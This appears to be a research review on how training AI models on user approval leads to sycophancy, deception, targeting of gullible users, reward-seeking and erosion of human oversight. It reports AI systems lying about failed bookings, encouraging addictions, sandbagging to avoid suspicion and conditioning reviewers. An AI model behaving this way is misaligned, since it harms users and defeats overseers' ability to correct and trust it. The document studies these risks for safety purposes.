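In simulations, language models trained on users' approval learned to lie, to encourage bad decisions and to single out the people most likely to reward them for it. Williams and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which models acted on an incentive to influence users. The best-known case in a real product, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, was milder. The chatbot flattered everyone, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

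### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies have good reasons to train language models on users' ratings. These ratings are free, unlike those of paid raters, and they show what keeps customers happy. To study the effects of this practice, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already undergone safety training, over repeated rounds of conversations with simulated users.

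A second language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from that user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that learns from individual good or bad labels without needing side-by-side comparisons, then made replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely. The researchers repeated this process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations and never used one twice, so the chatbot couldn't do well by memorising them.

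| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel or event | Keeping quiet about an error in the booking tool | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky act | The user going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
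| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting, although it sometimes gave poor advice on risky acts and already agreed too readily with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever, said it was proud of her and advised her on how to go unnoticed. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

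The advice setting comes closest to the two-round example of the coding agent and its reviewer. The user hasn't decided what to do. One user, stressed by work, asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot replies, the simulator estimates how likely the user now is to go ahead, and the program draws the outcome at random from that estimate. Users who go ahead have a good time, at least at first, and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly:

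chatbot's advice → user's decision → later rating

Training scored each conversation by its average rating, so a reply could raise the score by changing what the user did next. Although nobody had told the chatbot to change anyone's decisions, it learned to give replies that made users much more likely to make the risky choice.

The researchers built in the link between the risky act and better ratings, which they admit is unrealistic. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to use such a link during training, but doesn't show how common these links are.

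The chatbot also steered users mostly through what it said and left out. It praised the pharmacist, but the simulated users couldn't learn from praise as a person might, because each one took part in a single short conversation. These results support the claim that training can teach an AI to influence people for the sake of its own score, but they don't show that training would lead it to reward people's decisions on a schedule, as the imaginary coding agent does.

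### Picking out the people who can be fooled

Most people seeking help with an addiction would probably not approve of a chatbot that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The "gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and notes in the chatbot's memory described them as gullible or overdependent on it. The others preferred sound advice, and the notes described them as independent.

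Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising the other 98% properly. To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If the chatbot encourages everyone, the average rating changes by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3, a loss of 2.88 points. If it encourages only the gameable users, their ratings rise by 3 points and the others stay the same. A small gameable share therefore makes flattering everyone a bad strategy, but hardly affects the strategy of flattering only gameable users. The researchers found little sign of this targeting fading as the gameable share shrank.

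The notes about gullibility might seem to make gameable users too easy to identify, so the team tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of the two kinds of user. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use the original notes. This may be because the safety-trained model was at first more careful with people described as gullible, while a favourite colour would not prompt such caution.

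In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. With less information to tell users apart, the chatbot gave harmful replies to more people who hadn't rewarded them.

An AI trained on users' approval can learn to pick out people who are easily led without a theory of who they are, as long as something in the record correlates with generous ratings. An agent that could see the code reviewer's past comments would have many possible cues, perhaps including the time of day when she tends to stop asking questions.

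### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then gave their trained models two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether the model agrees with a wrong answer when the user suggests it alongside a quiz question, for example by saying "I think the answer is" and then naming it. The second measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution is more favourable when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.

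Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained models scored about the same as the original chatbot.

The behaviour probably didn't show up in the tests because nothing in them set it off. Quiz questions, for example, don't involve a lonely gambler who trusts the chatbot completely. It is less likely that the models had learned tricks too narrow to show up elsewhere, because the behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to new settings. The model trained to give advice on risky acts, for example, consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tried it in that setting.

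The researchers also had one trained model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, to see whether its reasoning would reveal manipulation. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it included a plan to tell a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction that he needed a small dose to get through his working week. The reasons listed included "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy".

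The scratchpads show that this sort of training can distort a model's explanations even when nobody trains the explanations themselves. A monitor that looked for openly hostile plans would have found very few. The scratchpads are less reliable as evidence of deliberate manipulation. The prompt had pressed the model to keep asking itself why until it reached the root of its motives, so it may have invented motives in response. Written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produces an answer.

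### Remedies that helped and remedies that backfired

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of good and bad answers. It made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these collections supplied up to 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was under control.

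The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and veto the harmful ones, however much the user had liked them. The team tried guiding the veto with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the versions was clearly best.

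In the therapy and political settings, the veto model recognised harmful conversations well and removed much of the worst material from the training data. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. If slightly worse advice consistently earns slightly better ratings, training may push the chatbot to give worse advice than anything the filter let through.

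In the booking and advice settings, the veto model overlooked too much. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot then learned to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who were talked out of a trip might never suspect anything, whereas they would discover a false booking at the airport, if not before. The veto model missed this tactic even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

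The software company would run the same risk if it added a filter that caught false statements in its agent's messages. The agent could no longer earn approvals by lying about test results, but it could still earn them by making some true results easy to overlook.

### Are simulated users good enough?

Language models played the users in these experiments, so no real person rated anything. Parts of the set-up were contrived. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up risky habits were glad they had. Simulated gullible users may also behave more consistently than real ones.

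Williams and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and that their results require only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones. Some people do want encouragement for a bad habit, and some will rate a chatbot before they discover that it has misled them. They also cite work with human evaluators by Wen and colleagues, in which approval training made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. They think paid raters are harder for a model to manipulate than users, because it normally knows nothing about the raters and can learn only tricks that work on people in general. It can learn much more about a user from their messages and saved history.

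The point about small minorities of users is a good one, but it leaves some questions open. The experiments used the 2% mixture only in the therapy setting, so the idea that a chatbot would seek out the users most likely to enjoy a risky act is an extrapolation. The simulator also rated every conversation, whereas real users seldom click thumbs up or down, and do so for many reasons, including slow replies. A weak signal from a few of them could get lost. But 2% of a hundred million users is two million people, which may be enough for the pattern to show.

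The experiments provide little evidence about slow influence because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than before. The mathematics of longer horizons gives some reason to expect that better training methods might change that result, but these experiments can't confirm it. They do give strong reason not to assume that safety training will survive a reward that conflicts with it.

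### The GPT-4o update

About half a year after this work first appeared, something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

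OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a passage from a later account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

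*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off" before its launch. OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy. It launched the model after automated tests looked fine and users responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people.

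The A/B tests didn't help because they measured whether users liked the new version, and the update had partly trained it to be liked. A second measure of approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning approval. The testers' unease was more informative because it came from a different kind of judgement, but the larger A/B tests outweighed it.

It is uncertain how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that each may have played a part. Sycophancy can also come from the text that models first learn from, and Williams and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how much comes from that text and how much from training on feedback. The episode is evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the ratings.

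The problem with the update was also fairly easy to catch, because it flattered users indiscriminately and those who disliked it posted their conversations online. If it had flattered only the users who rewarded flattery, as the simulated therapist did, most users would never have seen the flattery, and those who did would have liked it.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, although a longer horizon can create an influence incentive of its own.

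### Models that aim at the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "reward-seeking" to mean a model's tendency to work out what its grader wants and aim for that. Their post accompanies the paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader.

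To measure this, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that wanted one thing and a rival authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that wanted the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader is said to want it − rate when the grader is said to want the opposite

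A model that ignored its grader would score zero or less. The researchers put the beliefs into the documents because a capable model may not believe a claim in its instructions. When told directly about a conflict between a grader and its users, GPT-5.5 treated the scenario as a test and sided with the users.

Some of the preferences were trivial, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Another concerned honesty. In that test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

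| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% is less surprising than the 9%. The 9% shows that the model could keep its word, and that it did so when it believed the grader cared.

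To check their measure, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the company's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a copy that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

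None of the o3 versions had been through safety training, so they weren't the versions customers used. The finding also may not hold for every model. In a LessWrong post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it suggests that the training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

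Other leading models show signs of it, however. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also describes a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

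Unlike the automated graders in the o3 experiments, the code reviewer has feelings that an AI could flatter and habits it could change. If the coding agent sought reward as strongly as the later version of o3, and treated her verdict as the one that counted, it would have reason to learn what she fails to catch and to adjust when a new reviewer took over.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

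*Physics of RL*, an earlier post built around a simplified mathematical model, proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards each get 10,000 chances to be reinforced. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick gets only 100 chances, while the general strategy still gets 10,000.

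The general strategy may start out very rare, but in the post's model, enough variety can make up for this. Each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, turns arguments like this into a framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. The paper likewise predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

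This is awkward for developers, because training with varied users is also the usual way to stop a chatbot from relying on narrow tricks. A chatbot trained with many kinds of user may stop relying on a compliment that works only on some of them and instead get better at guessing what each person wants to hear. Nobody has yet shown this happening with human approval, but the 2% experiment was a small version of it, since the highest-scoring chatbot there learned to treat two kinds of user differently.

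### Can training remove sycophancy?

Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots haven't become steadily more sycophantic, and there is good evidence that training can reduce the kinds of sycophancy that existing tests measure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy. Working on one fault at a time, each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single processor, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults while mostly preserving the models' abilities. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The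 agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each to attempt the same problems.

A developer that can measure a form of sycophancy can probably now reduce it quickly and cheaply. Forms that nobody is measuring are harder to address. Williams and colleagues' safety data also improved test scores, but their simulated therapist kept encouraging addictions. The longer conversations in Chen and colleagues' checks test a model harder than a quiz does, but they would expose targeted flattery only if a simulated user happened to have the trait the model had learned to look for. Reward-seeking models pose a further problem because a safety test is itself a kind of grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model to behave may only teach it what the test rewards.

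According to Williams and colleagues, the most reliable way to look for targeted behaviour is to examine conversations like those used in training. Usually only the developer has such conversations.

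## How would rewarded decisions weaken human oversight?

Rewards for smooth approvals would probably weaken oversight by making people slower to object, even if they could still spot faults as well as before. Their record might improve while this happened. Studies of radiologists, people searching for rare targets and users of coding agents support parts of this account, but no known study shows an AI conditioning the people who oversee it.

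### Where people judge AI

The imaginary code reviewer has one of many jobs in which a person's verdict limits what an AI can do. Depending on the job, a mistake may show up within minutes or never.

| Job | What the person decides | When a wrong approval comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers for training | Which of two answers is better | Possibly never, because nobody looks at the rating again |
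| Approving an agent's steps | Whether it may run a command | At once if files vanish, much later if data leaks |
| Reviewing code | Whether the code goes into the product | When someone triggers the fault |
| Checking medical or lending recommendations | Whether to follow them | Months later, or never if a lender turned away someone who would have repaid |
| Auditing an AI system | Whether it meets a standard | When it causes harm that the audit should have prevented |

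Until a mistake becomes visible, people get only the feedback the job provides, such as thanks, a score or a shorter queue.

### How accuracy can rise while protection falls

Psychologists analyse judgements like these with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a fault. Sensitivity is how well a judge can tell bad items from good ones. The criterion is how suspicious an item must look before the judge flags it. If the code reviewer starts passing more bad code, she may have become worse at telling it from good code, or she may now need stronger signs of a fault before she flags it.

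Suppose we can score how suspicious each piece of code seems to her. Sound code averages 0 and faulty code averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages, which is 2. A neutral criterion lies halfway between them, at 1. If she flags everything above that, she flags 84% of the faulty code and 16% of the sound code.

Suppose she sees 1,000 items, 20 of them faulty, and rewards for smooth approvals raise her criterion from 1 to 2.

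| | Neutral criterion | Criterion raised by 1 | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 20 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 980 sound items | 156 | 22 | 0 |
| Decisions that are right | 84% | 97% | 98% |

Her accuracy goes up because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. She correctly approves 134 more sound items, which raises her score far more than missing 7 more faults lowers it. But 10 faults now get through instead of 3, even though nobody has told her anything false and she can still detect faults as well as before. A manager who judged reviewers by accuracy would rate her higher after the change, and would rate someone who approved everything higher still.

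A higher criterion can also be the right choice. The change prevents 134 false alarms but misses 7 more faults, so it is worthwhile if a missed fault does less than roughly 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a misaligned button, but probably not of a flaw that exposes customers' bank details. A reviewer who considered these harms might raise her criterion for some code and lower it for the rest, whereas rewards for approval would push her to raise it for all code.

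### Can rewards move the criterion?

Experimenters deliberately use payoffs to shift people's criterion. In a memory experiment in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants earned money for every correct answer, and the researchers varied the penalties for errors to make participants more or less willing to say they recognised an item. The researchers used real money because participants in an earlier experiment with imaginary stakes had set their criteria poorly. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* describes an experiment in which participants watched a rapid stream of images for targets, and in some blocks heard an unpleasant tone whenever they missed one. The researchers also told participants to report as many targets as possible, so the experiment can't show what the tone would have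 done by itself. The reviewer's form works on the same principle as the tone but in the opposite direction, because it makes flagging unpleasant.

Because faults are rare, a reviewer's criterion can rise even if nobody rewards approvals. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The adversary in the go/no-go experiment exploited a related weakness by rearranging common and rare shapes.

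Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how people's judgement changes when targets are rare. People's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. But the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, and the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers.

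More surprisingly, the criterion rose further when people learned after every item whether they had been right. This feedback was usually truthful, but when targets are rare, most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues think this strengthens people's tendency to give that answer. The software company could therefore cause the same problem by showing a harmless-looking green tick after each correct decision, because if 98% of the code is sound, nearly all the ticks will follow approvals.

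The figures in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* are much like those in the worked example. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 10%, people found 40% of the targets instead of 58%, and correctly passed 99.6% of empty images instead of 98%. In a set where 10% of images have a target, either pattern of decisions would be right about 94% of the time. The accuracy score would therefore barely change, even though people were finding almost a third fewer targets.

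Feedback and rewards can also make people more vigilant. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that exaggerating how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task made them too ready to flag, reversing the usual pattern. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect of rarity when people searched for several targets at once. Both results fit the earlier distinction between steering and good feedback, because the effect depends on which decisions earn the reward. A company could use feedback and rewards to make reviewers more careful, just as an agent could use them to make reviewers more lenient.

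### Trusting a system that is usually right

An AI also affects its overseer's judgement by recommending an answer. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

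The initial run of correct suggestions resembles the trust game, where the MAX adversary repaid investors generously before it began to keep the money. But the radiologists' AI did not exist, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a product that a hospital would keep using. The experiment shows how much a trusted system can mislead experts when it fails, but gives little evidence of how often that happens in a clinic.

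Some training in using AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. In an earlier study of electrocardiograms, which *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

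Accepting recommendations is usually sensible, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which correct AI advice made 223 health professionals far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. Whether the system helps or harms overall depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its errors are. The same article reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, and that explanations of how the AI reached its answer don't reliably help.

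*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign of such deference. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance and found no systematic difference, in diagnosis or anything else. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. We can't tell from it how they would have responded to a plausible error, because the researchers didn't plant any.

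None of these experiments rewarded people for agreeing with the AI. But agreeing saves effort and, with a good system, usually turns out well, so people are rewarded for it in ordinary use. An agent might make the code reviewer lenient without thanking her, just by being right about everything she has time to check.

### What users of coding agents approve

Millions of people now do a small amount of oversight when they use coding agents. Many of these agents ask for permission by default before they run a command or change a file, and a user may see dozens of these requests in a day.

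According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue". A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but people may reject a plan they consider safe because they prefer a different approach.

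In a more informative experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable.

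Anthropic was arguing for that checker, which was about to replace manual approval as the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth request, which could account for some of the decline. The catch rate alone also can't show whether the testers had a high criterion or weren't reading at all. Telling these apart would require knowing how often they refused safe commands.

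Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. It notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a refusal. Refusing a request may therefore lead to another one, while approving it ends the interruption. The code reviewer faces a similar imbalance, but in the study it is a by-product of making agents persistent.

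*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do; for example, it might name a script without showing its contents. People who lose files are more likely to file a report than people who don't, so these reports can help explain how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

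Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people in their first 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. That would be a reasonable way to oversee an agent, and possibly a better one.

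The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Why users interrupt matters more than how often. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). If Claude classified them correctly, these users were paying attention to whether the work was going well, which isn't quite the same as watching for harm, particularly harm that leaves the work looking fine.

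*Let the Agent Do It?* and Anthropic's figures concern single actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied permission requests and code review separately, although a developer using a coding agent now faces both. It cites work in which developers found an agent's unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

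*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined whether people catch faults in an agent's finished work. Participants were often very confident after missing a silent defect, meaning one that caused no visible failure, and learning how the previous round had turned out didn't correct their confidence. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correctly completed task came in between. The numbers are small, and the study calls this evidence suggestive. If the result holds, a single piece of good work may undo most of the caution created by a visible failure.

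### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Approval training could also weaken oversight by changing the work that people judge. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval and had people judge their answers before and after training.

In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

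| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, a model imitating people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate, and the people judging them were making an effort. On the programming task, the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. On the questions, the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence.

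Later work casts serious doubt on the explanation for why these models became so misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task had never seen the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The models in training saw only the beginning of each story, which did not contain the answer in about 87% of cases. Without that information, a model can't learn to be correct and can only learn to persuade. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often have to work without complete information.

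Chandna and colleagues then repeated the second of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. They had the computing budget to repeat only one set-up, and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also found some shortened problems in the programming task, where a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

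All three critics consider the risk that Wen's team described plausible, and one of them, Carroll, also worked on the experiments in which chatbots learned to exploit simulated users. They object that this experiment can't show how often ordinary training with paid raters produces the problem. The experiment still shows that careful, motivated judges accepted many more of the wrong answers when those answers came from a model that had learned to sound right.

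*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After approval training, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the evaluator's top rating. In a marketplace scenario, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

In terms of the worked example, persuasive work of this kind lowers the reviewer's sensitivity by making faulty items look more like sound ones, and rewards for approval raise her criterion. An agent trained on her approval could do both, and the effects would compound. If faulty code averaged 1 on her scale of suspicion instead of 2, and rewards had moved her criterion to 2, she would catch only 3 of the 20 faults, though she would still be right 96% of the time.

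### When wrong verdicts become training data

If the company trains its agent on the reviewer's verdicts, her leniency also affects the code the agent writes next. With a neutral criterion, she approves 84% of sound code and 16% of faulty code, so writing sound code raises the agent's chance of approval by 68 percentage points. After rewards raise her criterion, she approves 98% of sound code and 50% of faulty code, and the gain shrinks to 48 points. If faults also become harder to see, as in the last example, the gain shrinks to 14 points, and a shortcut that often produces faults may then be worth taking.

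A routine check of the data might not reveal this. With the neutral criterion, 159 of her 1,000 verdicts are wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. With the raised criterion, only 32 are wrong. Steering therefore makes her data look much more accurate, even though she now approves half of the faults.

People may not notice when a verdict on record isn't the one they gave (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one and explained their choice. Four times each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases, and many explained what was good about the answer they had rejected. Some probably sensed that something was off, since 40% showed some form of awareness, but the data would still have contained the wrong verdict. The participants had little reason to care about these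 answers, so a professional defending a decision about her own company's code might do better.

Wu also measured how wrong verdicts affect a reward model trained on them. Wu randomly swapped a share of the preferences in a public dataset and trained two reward models on the result. The useful signal, meaning how far the model scores the better answer above the worse one, halved when about 16% of the preferences were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on the standard test barely fell at first, with the smaller model losing less than one percentage point when 10% of the preferences were swapped.

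When Wu swapped the preferences in the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the signal almost disappeared, but most of it remained when the clearest 30% were swapped instead. This is a problem for the reviewer's company, because a timely reward is most likely to change her decision when the options are close.

In a final test, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from up to 64 candidates. A model trained with half of the preferences swapped did no better than choosing at random, because its training data contained no information about which answers were preferred. But the scores of its selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Anyone watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

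Wu's swaps had no consistent direction, and random errors like these tend to cancel out over a large dataset. Errors caused by rewards for approval would mostly favour the agent, so they would not cancel out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on people's preferences can increase a model's agreement with their false beliefs. The more strongly training favours high-scoring answers, the further the model moves from its original behaviour, so a modest bias in the verdicts can become a strong tendency in the model. No study has traced the full loop, in which an AI rewards its reviewer, the reviewer's verdicts shift in its favour, and a successor is trained on those verdicts.

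Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but the tests required either training several models or a reference model known to be clean. A company whose only labels are the reviewer's own verdicts would have nothing clean to compare them with.

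## How could anyone tell that people are being steered?

The most reliable way to tell is to compare people who receive a system's rewards with similar people who don't. One person's record is much weaker evidence, because steering and ordinary learning can produce the same pattern in it. In the worked example, raising the code reviewer's criterion increases her approval rate from 83% to 97%. Her manager would see a similar rise if the agent had started writing better code, or if she had learned to recognise false alarms.

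Reading the log more closely might not help, because each thank-you is polite, each form has a purpose, and no single exchange shows that the AI thanks people only after they approve something.

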